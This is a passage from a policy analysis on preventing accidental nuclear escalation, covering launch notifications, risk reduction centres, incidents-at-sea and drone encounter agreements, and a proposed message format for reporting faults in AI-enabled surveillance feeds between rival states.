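It is harder to say how much protection has been lost. The ban protected sensors only as tools for checking treaty compliance, so it covered missile-warning satellites indirectly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* nevertheless credits it with reassuring each government that the other was not attacking its warning systems. Without the ban, analysts who see interference with a warning satellite could suspect that an attack has begun. This assessment seems right for peacetime, when a clear rule made an accident the more likely explanation, but the ban would have mattered less in a severe crisis, when such promises are least reliable.

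If the 1971 agreement still stands, Washington and Moscow must tell each other about dangerous interference with their warning systems, but New START no longer prohibits either of them from causing it. The Congressional Research Service reports that outside experts have suggested one possible replacement, a political promise not to interfere with monitoring or with nuclear command systems. The Service is unsure whether Russia would discuss such measures.

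### The rocket notice that went astray

A rocket launch can cause an alarm even when correct notice was sent in good time. In 1995 Norwegian scientists launched a large research rocket, a Black Brant XII, after notifying the Russian foreign ministry through the usual procedure. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, write that the notice never reached the defence ministry, for reasons still unknown, so the warning crews did not know what they were watching. By their account, President Boris Yeltsin put Russia's strategic forces on high alert and spent several minutes considering with his top commanders whether to activate the briefcases used to order a nuclear strike.

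Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it fair to assume that the notice would have arrived if Norway had been able to send it to Russia's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which is part of the defence ministry. It would have started much closer to the people who needed it. But nobody knows where or why the notice stopped, so it might still have got lost between the centre and the radar crews. The American centre, by contrast, belongs to the State Department, so a Russian message about a radar fault would have to pass from the diplomats to the military before it helped anyone at NORAD.

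### Forms that need no fresh approval

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in September 1987 to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres. Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had proposed more ambitious centres in 1983, which would have watched for dangerous incidents around the clock and held regular talks about nuclear doctrine. American negotiators suggested various roles, including giving notice of military exercises, but the Soviets insisted on a narrow nuclear one. The centres ended up exchanging the notices that treaties require. Operators are on duty at all hours and test the line every two hours by contacting their counterparts.

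Since 1988 the United States and Russia (then the Soviet Union) have had to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. The State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet* (1988) notes that earlier agreements covered only some launches. An incident in March 1980 shows the value of wider coverage. Soviet submarines launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands during training, and the warning system projected that one could be heading for an area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980). Senior American officers held an emergency conference. The sensors had detected a real missile, but advance notice of its planned impact area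 might have made the conference unnecessary.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov regard such notices as authorised in advance, because the two governments have already agreed on their contents. Nobody has to ask a minister before sending each one. Advance authorisation is probably the most useful feature to copy for a country like China, whose officers may wait days for permission to speak.

The centres can also carry a message that fits no form. On 11 September 2001 the United States raised its military alert level while the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the centre to tell Moscow about the higher alert and added, "This is not directed at Russia". Country A could send much the same message when it scatters its bombers because of the snowploughs, but it would be harder to believe. Country B would have to take A's word for the reason,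 whereas in 2001 the reason for the alert was on television.

Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, and Zhukov believe that the centres have reduced the risk of accidental war, but concede that little public evidence shows this. Their case rests largely on the contrast between 1995 and 2001. Message counts don't show whether the centres reduced the risk, but they do show what the centres are used for. In 2022 the American centre sent and received about 5,000 notifications, 2,073 of them under New START. The category closest to a software fault, cyber incidents, has been little used, with only 26 messages in the six years from 2017.

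Much of the old message traffic has since stopped. Russia suspended New START in February 2023, the United States kept sending notices voluntarily until June of that year, and the treaty has now expired. In 2023 both governments were still committed to exchanging missile-launch notices through the centres, and their operators were sending test messages several times a day. If that has continued, the line between the centres still works.

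### The joint centre that never opened

Sharing the warning data itself would go further than sending notices about it. American and Russian officers tried this once, at the end of 1999, when many people feared that computers would mishandle the change of date. They set up a temporary joint centre in Colorado Springs so that a computer fault would not lead to an accidental missile launch. The Federation of American Scientists calls the operation a success. It was an easy test in some ways, since both sides knew the date of the possible fault and neither could blame the other for it.

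Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed an agreement for a permanent version, the Joint Data Exchange Center, on 4 June 2000. The preamble to the *Russia-United States Memorandum of Agreement on Establishment of a Joint Center* (American Presidency Project, 2000) refers directly to the danger of a launch caused by a false warning. The plan was to spend $7 million converting an old schoolhouse north of Moscow by June 2001, according to Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (2000). Officers from both countries would have seen when and where each system had detected a launch, what type of missile it was and where it was expected to land.

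The centre never opened. The two governments could not agree on who would pay taxes on the project or who would be liable if something went wrong. Fox News (2015), in an article evidently written in 2001, adds that the plan lost momentum when George W. Bush replaced Clinton and reviewed American policy towards Moscow. The State Department's *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008) records that lawyers from both sides were still discussing liability in June 2008. These disputes probably would not have held up the project for eight years if either president had badly wanted it.

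Geoffrey Forden, one of the three analysts who studied Petrov's false alarm, doubted that Russian officers would rely on American data when relations were tense, which is when they would need it. He wanted Washington to help Russia repair its own warning system instead. If the American data had shown no launches on the night of Petrov's alarm, a suspicious Soviet officer could have reasoned that the United States would show the same thing if it were attacking.

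The objection is serious, but it overlooks what officers learn from routine data sharing. If the two systems' data had matched for hundreds of test launches, a sudden mismatch would at least suggest a fault in one of them and give an officer a reason to check. That record would not expose a deliberate lie, which a government could save for a crisis. Forden's alternative avoids the problem of trust, but for AI-enabled feeds it would mean helping a rival improve its targeting software, which no defence ministry is likely to accept.

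### Few launches, many tracks

All these arrangements depend on missile launches being rare and easy to describe. According to Hart and Goldwater's figures, few warnings reached senior officers. In 1979 NORAD and the other command posts held 1,544 routine conferences about readings that turned out to be harmless or about changes to the sensors, and 78 about possible threats to North America. In the 18 months to June 1980 they held only four threat assessment conferences, the next level up. They had never held a conference at the final level, which brings in the president.

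The hypothetical launcher feed that examines 10,000 tracks a day would produce about 37,000 alarms a year, nearly all of them false. If its owner had to notify a rival of each alarm, it would generate more than seven times as many messages as the American centre handled in 2022 for all its treaties and partners. The rival would soon stop reading them. A duty to notify would have to begin much later in the process, perhaps when officers call the equivalent of a threat assessment conference or when forces start to move.

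Missile warnings are also easier to check than vehicle identifications. Everyone knows within about half an hour whether a launch warning was real, but it may never become clear whether a vehicle that entered a forest was a missile launcher. A government could report that its screens had shown a missile attack by mistake, as the United States could have done after its false alarm in 1979, but it often won't know that it has mislabelled a lorry and so can't report the error.

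Secrecy causes the greatest difficulty. A state reveals little by announcing a missile test, which the other side's satellites would detect anyway, but a great deal by announcing where its mobile launchers will be tomorrow. Advance notice could therefore work for events a rival would see anyway, such as a large exercise or a test that disrupts satellite navigation, but not for the movements that launcher-hunting feeds are meant to find. For those movements, a government could realistically offer at most an explanation afterwards or an answer when the other side asks.

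China takes very little part in these agreements. It exchanges launch notices with Russia, but the American agreements described here are all with Moscow. In June 2023 the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, proposed launch notices among the five nuclear powers that hold permanent seats on the UN Security Council, and Gottemoeller and Zhukov propose that Britain, France and China open their own centres. Neither proposal had been adopted when they wrote. They think a Chinese paper from August 2023 offers an opening, because it puts preventing crises ahead of controlling them and routine notices are a form of prevention.

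## Incident-avoidance rules and uncrewed reconnaissance

China has been more willing to accept another form of prevention, rules of conduct for ships and aircraft that meet at sea. These incident-avoidance agreements govern the ships, aircraft and drones that collect surveillance data. They were written to prevent collisions and to keep nervous gun crews from opening fire, so only a few of their clauses could apply to the data itself.

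### How the 1972 agreement works

The model for other incident-avoidance agreements is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 25 May 1972. For much of the previous decade, the two countries' crews had buzzed each other, bumped hulls and staged mock attacks. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber made several close passes at an American aircraft carrier and then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its entire crew, according to *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012).

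Under the agreement, ships working close together must keep well clear of each other and stay out of the way of formations and of ships launching aircraft. Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes. They may not launch objects towards a passing ship or shine searchlights at its bridge. Pilots must approach with caution and may not perform aerobatics over ships.

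The agreement assumes that the two navies will spy on each other. A ship on surveillance duty has to stay far enough away to avoid a collision, and it must not "embarrass" the ship it is watching, which means forcing it into a risky evasive move. Soviet negotiators wanted a fixed stand-off distance, but the Americans refused, so the text gives no figure. The two governments left a committee to consider the "practical workability of concrete fixed distances" (agreement text, quoted in Raynova, 2016, *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*). Captains can manage without a figure, but a drone that steers itself needs one, and two navies' programmers could choose very different figures.

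Crews use a shared code to announce what they are about to do. For example, UY3 followed by a 2 means that a crew is preparing for gunnery practice and wants others to keep clear to the ship's east. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to the fleet, lists separate replies for signals that a crew has understood and signals it has received but not understood. Each side must warn mariners three to five days before actions that endanger ships or aircraft, such as live firing.

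After an incident, the two navies talk to each other directly. The American captain reports by message, and naval headquarters can raise the matter with the Russian naval attaché soon afterwards. Under the instruction, officers are not to call this a diplomatic protest. A fuller report follows within 15 working days, with a chronology, a list of the signals used and preferably video. The two navies discuss it at their annual review.

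The annual review continued even when relations were bad. In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Americans accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules six times in eight days around the USS Harlan County, which was watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's meeting. A Pentagon legal adviser argued that the meeting was the place to seek redress for violations, and the delegation went to Moscow as planned. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, adds that the Soviet officers kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The two navies were still meeting in July 2018, four years after Russia annexed Crimea, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018).

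According to Pedrozo, incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. Better relations in the early 1970s may explain part of that fall, but not why John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, was still satisfied with the agreement in 1983. Lehman said that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at the yearly review, "those practices stopped". After Soviet complaints, the Americans had also changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers. A yearly meeting is far too slow to correct a false alarm, but it could end a practice that keeps causing them, such as a flight pattern that the other side's software classifies as an attack run.

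### The 1989 clause on interference

The 1972 agreement applies only outside territorial seas. *Autonomy and International Stability* (Thomas Shugart, Center for a New American Security, 2024) cites a 1988 incident in which Soviet warships bumped American ones as a violation of the agreement. But Pedrozo places the bumping in waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed as its territorial sea. If that claim was valid there, the agreement did not apply.

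In 1987, Admiral William Crowe, who later reviewed the Iran Air shooting, suggested a similar forum for land and territorial waters. He signed the resulting Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities in Moscow in June 1989. The agreement covers four dangers: straying into the other side's territory, using lasers harmfully, hampering the other side's forces in a "Special Caution Area" that both governments have designated, and interfering with command and control networks.

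The *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (United Nations, 1990) defines interference as hampering, interrupting or limiting the signals and systems through which a military controls its people and equipment. The rule applies only in peacetime, to forces operating near each other, and only if the interference could injure people or damage equipment. Officers who detect it "may inform" the other side's officers, who must act quickly to end it, but only if their own investigation finds that they are causing it. Officers can communicate by radio on agreed frequencies, which is much faster than a hotline between capitals.

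A drone's control link fits this definition. A surveillance feed fits less easily, although a government could argue that its commanders use the feed to direct forces. Spoofing and data poisoning mostly fall outside the definition, because a false position signal can reach a receiver without hampering transmission, and the damage from a corrupted training image occurs months before forces meet. The clause also protects only armed forces, so it would not have covered the airliners that lost satellite navigation over the North Sea in November 2026.

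### What China has accepted

China is not a party to either of these agreements. The US–China Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998 provides for meetings about safety at sea but sets no rules of conduct. After the EP-3 collision in April 2001, the two sides held a special meeting under the agreement in September, more than five months later.

In 2014 Pacific navies, including those of China and the United States, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. The voluntary code lists English phrases and coloured flares for crews to use in different situations. It also advises commanders not to simulate attacks by aiming guns, missiles or fire-control radar at another ship, according to Naval Technology's *Pacific navies agree to adopt CUES to prevent conflicts*.

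Fire-control radar tracks a target so that a weapon can hit it. A ship's warning receiver detects the beam and alerts the crew that someone may be about to fire. Advising crews not to aim this radar at other ships therefore also means advising them not to trigger false warnings of attack. This is probably the closest existing rule to one about surveillance data.

The United States and China signed two memoranda later in 2014. One covers voluntary notice of major military activities, and the other sets rules for encounters, drawing on the naval code and the international collision regulations. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, which reports on a 2023 workshop, notes that the encounter rules' definition of a military vessel seems to exclude uncrewed craft.

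| Agreement | Parties | What it asks of forces that meet | Uncrewed craft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | US and Russia | Keep clear, signal, don't simulate attacks | Covers only crewed aircraft |
| Dangerous Military Activities, 1989 | US and Russia | Avoid four named dangers | Defines aircraft without requiring a crew |
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, 1998 | US and China | Nothing, but officials meet to discuss safety | No rules for any craft |
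| Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, 2014 | Pacific navies | Use standard phrases, don't simulate attacks | Mentions uncrewed aircraft but not full autonomy |
| Memorandum on encounters, 2014 | US and China | Follow the naval code and collision regulations | Seems to leave them out |

Another gap, according to Pedrozo, is that an agreement between navies would not apply to cargo ships and trawlers, even when they act for the government. In March 2009, two Chinese cargo ships tried to snag the cable of a sonar that the USNS Impeccable was towing south of China, while three Chinese government vessels joined the harassment. The United States has a similar arrangement with a private company, which has operated uncrewed Saildrone vessels for the US Navy in the Persian Gulf.

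### The glider and the Reaper

In December 2016, a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater glider, a type of drone, off the Philippines while the glider's mother ship, the USNS Bowditch, was trying to retrieve it. China's defence ministry said the crew had found an unidentified device and removed it to keep shipping safe. China returned the glider five days after seizing it.

The existing US–China rules covered the Bowditch, which was in no danger, but apparently not the glider. The 1972 agreement would not have helped much, because it has no clause against taking another navy's equipment. But under the American–Russian signal code, a crew can send NB1 and a number to say that it has unattached survey equipment in the water in a particular direction. If China had agreed to such a code, its ministry would have found it harder to call the glider unidentified. China might still have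 seized the glider, since the Americans were already on the radio asking for it back.

On 14 March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and then struck it. The drone crashed in international waters. Shugart argues in War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024) that the Russian manoeuvres would have violated the 1972 agreement if the drone had had a crew.

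The 1989 agreement comes closer to covering the Reaper, because it defines an aircraft as any military aircraft other than a spacecraft. But dangerous flying is not one of the four dangerous activities it lists. If Washington and Moscow had made that part of the Black Sea a Special Caution Area, the Russian pilots would have broken the clause against hampering the other side's forces. Either government can refuse to designate one, and Russia was very unlikely to agree to protect American reconnaissance during its war in Ukraine.

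Shugart himself doubts that rules would have prevented the collision, because a state that wants to break an agreement can do so. This argument is persuasive for the fuel dumping, which was clearly deliberate, but less so for the impact, which also endangered the Russian pilot and may have been a mistake. Pilots trained to keep a minimum distance from drones might harass them without hitting them. A rule would also have made the collision a violation to raise at the annual review, with the drone's video as evidence.

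### Rules for craft without crews

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). The agreement would set rules for how autonomous craft behave near another country's forces. Governments could also share information about planned deployments in disputed areas and talk over a military hotline when something went wrong. Horowitz and Scharre want the rules to be self-enforcing, so that a state would hurt its own interests by breaking them. For example, a country could declare that its autonomous ships will never fire first but will fire back. If every navy did the same, none would gain by shooting first.

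They also warn that such rules can collapse. In the First World War, submarines had to surface and expose themselves to attack to obey the old law on stopping merchant ships, so their commanders stopped obeying it. Operators of a reconnaissance drone could face a similar choice if a rule required it to broadcast its position when it needed to stay hidden.

Kahn (2023), in *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare*, makes a similar proposal but focuses more on the aftermath of an accident. Militaries have no established protocol for an incident in which no person at the scene made the decision. Kahn wants an agreed procedure that lets both governments de-escalate, along with a basic standard of responsibility that would prevent a government from disowning a drone's actions by blaming its software.

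Shugart's 2024 report gives a more specific sequence. The United States and its allies would first declare rules for their own uncrewed craft. The United States would then seek small changes through the existing US–China maritime talks, and only later a fuller agreement. This agreement would set radio frequencies for contact with uncrewed craft and ban nuclear weapons on them. Both sides would also agree not to blind the craft's navigation and collision-avoidance sensors or their control and communication systems. Either side could suspend everything except the nuclear ban at any time, which makes the agreement easier to sign but also easier to drop in a crisis.

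Shugart also wants uncrewed craft to be able to signal that nobody is controlling them. If a drone heading for a border did this, the other side's officers could rule out at least one hostile explanation, provided they believed the signal. But a drone whose navigation had been spoofed would not detect that it was off course, so it would not send the signal.

Some governments may prefer to leave drones unprotected. Shugart describes uncrewed craft as a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, because a state can destroy one to show resolve without killing anybody. If a treaty protected drones as strongly as crewed aircraft, their owner might feel obliged to retaliate for a loss it would otherwise have accepted. The United States lost a Reaper in 2023 and did not strike back, which gives this argument some support. The argument is weaker for a drone that supplies a warning feed, because its owner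 would also lose some of its warning data and might suspect that an attack is coming.

### Which clauses could reach the data

The table separates what these rules do for a ship or drone from what they could do for surveillance data. In the data column, the entries on blinding, communications and marking draw on Shugart or on Horowitz and Scharre, and the rest are extrapolations from the old rules.

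| Rule | For the platform | For the data |
|---|---|---|
| Don't simulate attacks | Don't aim weapons at a ship | Don't send a sensor signals that imitate an attack |
| Don't blind | Don't shine searchlights at a bridge | Don't blind a drone's navigation sensors |
| Don't interfere with communications | Leave the ship's radio alone | Leave the drone's data link alone |
| Mark and signal | Show what a craft is and where it is going | Give the other side's analysts a label they can check |
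| Warn in advance | Keep ships out of a firing area | Tell analysts which strange readings to expect |
| Watch from a safe distance | Prevent collisions | No effect on what the watcher records or concludes |

Shugart's rule on blinding would protect the sensors a drone needs to fly safely. It does not mention the camera that takes the intelligence pictures, and a state hiding its launchers would probably insist on the right to dazzle that camera. The rule would still help the feed by keeping the drone's pictures matched to the right place, but only if it covered spoofing as well as blinding. Otherwise, a lawyer could argue that a receiver that accepts a false signal has not been blinded.

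Horowitz and Scharre suggest using paint, lights or radio broadcasts to show how autonomous a craft is. A rival can check a craft's reported position by radar but can't confirm from the outside how much the craft decides for itself. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal people trust but misunderstand could be at least as dangerous as no signal. Shugart points out that a rival may also provoke an uncrewed craft just to see how its makers programmed it. An "autonomous" label would show the rival which craft to provoke. It would be safer to mark a craft only as uncrewed and give its country and a radio frequency.

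### The argument over cyberspace

Experts have debated whether the 1972 rules can work for activity that doesn't involve ships or aircraft. Bahney, Reiber and colleagues (2021), in *The Pro and Contra of an Incidents at Sea Agreement for Cyberspace*, argue that they can't. Cyberspace has no equivalent of the high seas, because an intruder is always using equipment that somebody owns and that is in some country's territory. Two intruders who meet on the same network are unlikely to damage each other as two ships might. Hackers also don't usually reveal their malware to frighten the other side, so cyberspace has little equivalent to aiming a gun.

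Alexander Klimburg, who wrote the other half of the paper, would ban effects rather than try to define a cyber weapon. Leaving large encrypted files with no apparent use for spying inside a power company's network would count as simulating an attack. Aggressive scanning of a network would resemble shining a searchlight at a ship's bridge, since it can make the defenders think a serious attack is coming. Klimburg would also borrow the Special Caution Area from the 1989 agreement to put nuclear command networks off limits to all cyber activity. Both sides would have to agree on each area.

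Most of the objections from Bahney and colleagues do not apply to reconnaissance drones, which fly over the high seas, can collide, and can be threatened by a fighter pilot in plain view. The 1972 agreement is therefore a good model for drones as platforms. But the objections apply fully to the data, because it is stored on a country's own computers, which saboteurs break into unseen, and not in a shared space like the high seas that an agreement could regulate.

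Klimburg's focus on effects partly avoids this problem. A rule against making a warning system report a false attack would cover both radio signals and intrusions without having to define a cyber weapon or an AI system. The victim would still have to find out who caused the false report.

### Nobody can see the software

An agreement on AI-enabled craft would have to specify which craft it covers. Colin Kahl argues that outsiders can hardly tell whether a drone uses AI, which he calls part of a "double distinguishability" problem. A remotely piloted drone can become autonomous through a software update, or when it loses its radio link, without looking any different.

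Horowitz and Scharre reply that other forces can see how a craft behaves even though they cannot see its code. Other forces could use radar to check compliance with a hypothetical rule to stay 500 metres away, whether a person or software was steering. Shugart's project applied the same idea by covering all uncrewed craft, autonomous or not. Founders Pledge, which helped fund the project, agrees with that choice because nobody can verify from a distance whether a craft is autonomous.

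Incident-avoidance rules for drones address collisions well but surveillance feeds only partly. The software that turns a drone's pictures into a list of possible launchers may run in a building a thousand kilometres away, and a crewed patrol aircraft can supply the pictures equally well. Rules about drones would not cover the crewed aircraft, and observers could learn nothing about the software by watching either one. A rule that depended on whether a feed used AI would therefore be nearly unenforceable. A rule against sending false attack signals would avoid this problem because it would protect the sensor whatever software processed the data.

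### Whether rules make surveillance legitimate

China objects to much of the surveillance that these rules would make safer. It claims the right to restrict military activity in its exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. The United States says the law of the sea gives coastal states rights over resources in the zone but not the right to stop foreign militaries from gathering intelligence there. If China agreed to rules for American drones in the zone, it could appear to consent to their presence. This is the legal form of the "seatbelts" objection to hotlines.

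Pedrozo, a former US Navy lawyer who worked on the 1998 agreement, fears the opposite. He expects China to use any negotiation to demand stand-off distances, then fewer flights, and finally none. The Soviet Union also asked for stand-off distances in the early 1970s, but it wanted free movement for its own fleet and so had a reason to compromise. Pedrozo argued in 2012 that China had no such reason, though he allowed that it might change its position once its navy operated further from home. In practice China has moved somewhat, using the freedom it denies to others when it sent an intelligence ship to watch American-led exercises off Hawaii in 2014.

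The United States and China have reached limited agreements without settling their legal dispute. China accepted the code that Pacific navies adopted in 2014 even though, according to gCaptain's *Pacific accord on maritime code could help prevent conflicts*, it was unclear whether the text did anything to resolve China's objection to American surveillance. The 1989 agreement states that it does not affect either side's rights of navigation and overflight. A US–China text on drones could say that neither side accepts the other's view of the law. That wording might satisfy the lawyers, but it would not address China's complaint that making flights safer leads to more of them.

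Rules about data may be easier to agree on than rules about drones. A promise not to send signals that imitate an attack would protect China's coastal radars as well as American sensors at sea, and China could accept it without approving any reconnaissance flights. Both militaries would have to give up some electronic deception in peacetime, just as the American and Soviet navies gave up pointing their guns at each other.

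## What a notification about a faulty feed would say, and when it would be sent

A promise not to imitate attacks would not help when a feed goes wrong by itself. One side would then have to notify or question the other, and no agreement in force contains a form for doing so about an AI-enabled feed. The United States and China are negotiating two arrangements that might include one. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), they announced a channel for AI-related incidents on 26 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, and China said they would also sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries. Defence officials met about crisis communications on 2 and 3 November. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that the American side gave no details of any specific agreement. More precise descriptions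 of what a message would contain are still only proposals.

### An error that put warplanes in the air

During the 2026 war with Iran, an American military analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship. The chatbot drew on open sources and secret signals intelligence, and according to the resulting report, the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The US military prepared to seize the ship, and warplanes were already in the air when officials rechecked the report and realised that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged ‘nuclear’ cargo* relays this account from CNN, which quoted one source saying the report "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, so the account relies on unnamed sources.

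The chatbot answered one question rather than supplying a continuing feed, but its error led to military action in much the same way. Somebody found the error by rereading the report. Asking China about the ship probably would not have helped, because China would have denied the cargo whether or not it was there, and if the report had been true, the question would have warned the crew.

Once the aircraft had taken off, the Americans had something to explain, at least if Chinese forces had noticed the aircraft. There is no public evidence that they explained the flight. When reporters asked about the episode, China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of it, according to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary. A question sent before the flight would have been a different message from an explanation sent after it, with different risks for the sender.

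### Four kinds of message

| Message | Occasion | When to send it | What the sender wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | The sender's forces or software acted on bad data | As soon as the sender knows, even if the cause is unclear | The other side does not retaliate |
| Query | The sender's feed shows a threat | After a person has checked the alarm and before forces move | An explanation it can check |
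| Interference report | A third party seems to be sending false signals | When the signals could affect warnings or moving forces | To learn whether the other side sees them too |
| Advance notice | A planned test or exercise will look threatening to software | At least a day ahead | The other side's analysts expect it |

India's accidental missile launch shows the risk of a late correction. On 9 March 2022, a BrahMos cruise missile left Sirsa in northern India and came down about seven minutes later near Mian Channu in Pakistan. It hurt nobody, but Wallin and Reddie (2023) recall in *Time to Act* fears that Pakistan might respond in kind. India did not publicly acknowledge the launch until 11 March, a day after Pakistan's military had described it at a press conference.

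A message could hardly have reached Pakistan's air-defence crews while the missile was flying. India's silence did its harm over the next two days, when Pakistani officers had to work out from a radar track and some wreckage whether they were looking at an accident, a test of their defences or a failed attack. India's eventual explanation could also look like a reply to the press conference. Even without knowing what had gone wrong, India could have sent a useful message on the first evening, saying only that it had not meant to fire the missile and that no more were coming.

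The International Atomic Energy Agency's emergency system, which Wallin and Reddie suggest as a model, lets a country send an urgent notification first and follow-up information later. It has more than 1,000 registered users in over 150 countries. But a country can miss a mislabelled vehicle in its own feed much more easily than a nuclear accident. If the deadline for notifying others starts only when the defence ministry discovers an error, the ministry has a small incentive not to look.

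Interference reports would cover cases such as the false ship positions in the Black Sea, where both sides' navies receive the same bad data from a third party. The old ATOM 333 message already does part of this for missile-warning systems. Wallin and Reddie add that incident notices can warn others whose systems have the same weakness. Two rival navies that track the same merchant ships would both gain from such a warning. But a state that found poisoned pictures of military vehicles in a public dataset might prefer to say nothing, because a warning could help its rival repair the detector used to find that state's launchers.

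An advance notice of an exercise should describe what the other country will be able to observe, including the area, the hours, the rough number of vehicles and any effect on satellite navigation. Country A can't know which patterns country B's software flags as threatening, and B won't reveal them, because that would also show A how to avoid detection. In a reply published with Sisson's model of AI-powered crises, Colin Kahl suggests that the United States and China notify each other of peacetime exercises that use AI, such as those with drone swarms, and share safety lessons afterwards. For feeds, the use of AI is the wrong test, because B's software reacts to how A's exercise looks, whatever software A uses to run it. A hundred lorries with human drivers could set off more alarms than a small swarm.

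A report after the exercise would help B, perhaps too much, because B's engineers could use it to label that night's images correctly and train their detector on them. Correctly labelled images of a rival's forces are the training data that militaries most lack.

### What the form would ask

The fullest list of contents comes from an international relations scholar at Peking University. Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI’s Military Applications*, wants a US–China channel with a narrow task. Officers would not use it to solve a crisis or to settle blame while events were still unfolding. They would use it to establish whether a dangerous AI-related anomaly is "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading". Qi's template for the first exchange has five items:

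- the time window
- the affected sector
- preliminary confidence in attribution
- indicators of potential spoofing
- steps taken to contain the spread

Qi does not define the five conditions, but they apply fairly well to feeds. An anomaly is real if a launcher did move, and local if it affects only one sensor or one base. Snow or a bad software update can degrade a feed. A feed is spoofed if somebody is sending it false signals, and an error is spreading if other systems or forces have begun to act on it. These conditions overlap, since a degraded feed can still detect a real launcher. The form should therefore let an officer answer yes, no or don't know for each.

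A notification about a faulty feed needs two more items. B can see A's bombers but not A's feed, so A should state which forces have moved because of the alarm. A should also say when it will write again, so that B does not have to guess what half an hour of silence means.

The item on attribution is awkward because usually nobody knows in the first ten minutes who is responsible, and naming a suspect would turn a request for help into an accusation. The form could have a field for the cause instead (weather, software, interference or unknown), which would keep most of what Qi wants. It should leave out the model's confidence score, because the same score can mean very different things in two countries, and B would learn more from "seen by one source" than from a score of 0.93.

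Kahl would add a shared classification of failures and incidents, sorted by risk, volume and time, and standard procedures for communicating when AI-enabled platforms cause unintended effects. With an agreed list, a duty officer could send a short code, as with the ATOM messages. Kahl also wants common definitions of Sisson's categories, such as intentional and accidental disruption. Those would suit investigators' later report. The codes for a first message should describe symptoms, because the duty officer can see that ship positions have jumped, or that test data has appeared on a live screen, but not whether anybody meant it to happen.

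Sun Chenghao's proposed detailed error log would help the same officer. It would record each case in which a system's output differed greatly from what its operators expected, such as a drone misidentifying a target. If the officer could see in the log that the detector had mistaken snowploughs for launchers twice last winter, they might not need to ask B anything.

The notification could also include whether a person approved the move, given the understanding between Trump and Xi on human involvement. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes that understanding once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering "major military actions". Sending a drone towards a border might count only under the broader wording. A "yes" would not reassure B much, since the person who approved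 the move may have believed a false alarm.

### Snowploughs at two in the morning

Suppose countries A and B have agreed on such a form, and duty officers on both sides may send it without asking a minister. At 02:10, in falling snow, a thermal camera on one of A's drones films three vehicles leaving B's missile base. A's software labels them as launchers with a score of 0.93. The watch officer opens the images at 02:12 and can't tell what the vehicles are. A satellite will pass over at 02:50. In the earlier version of this scenario, A scattered its bombers at this point, but this time the officer sends a query first.

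| Field | A's query, 02:18 | What A withholds | B's reply, 02:29 | What B withholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time window | 01:50 to 02:10 | When the drone arrived | Work began at 01:45 and should end by 04:00 | The base's usual night routine |
| Area | A square 20 km across | Which gate the drone is watching | The road from the northern gate | The state of every other road |
| Observation | Three large vehicles leaving a military site | The images, the type of sensor and the score | Three snowploughs | Where the launchers are |
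| Cause | Unknown | The software's record in snow | Routine road clearing | Why this road has to be clear tonight |
| Signs of spoofing | None seen | How little it has been able to check | None seen | What its own monitoring can detect |
| Forces that have left base | None | Bomber crews are on their way to their aircraft | None | How ready its launch crews are |
| Next message | By 02:40 | What it will do if nobody answers | On request | How much the duty officer may say without permission |

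B's centre confirms receipt at 02:19, and its duty officer rings the base two minutes later. The guard at the gate takes until 02:27 to find whoever sent out the ploughs. B sends its reply at 02:29, 11 minutes after the query and 19 minutes after the alarm.

A's analysts now know what to look for, and at 02:34 they notice that the road behind the vehicles shows up differently from the road ahead, as it would if the vehicles were clearing snow. At 02:40 A writes that it has B's reply and will write again by 03:00. The satellite images confirm that the road has been cleared, and A closes the exchange at 03:00 without saying how it checked.

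B's reply helped mainly because A could test it. It showed what the vehicles were, but A's staff may still wonder about B's intentions, because B's launchers would also need a clear road if they were about to leave.

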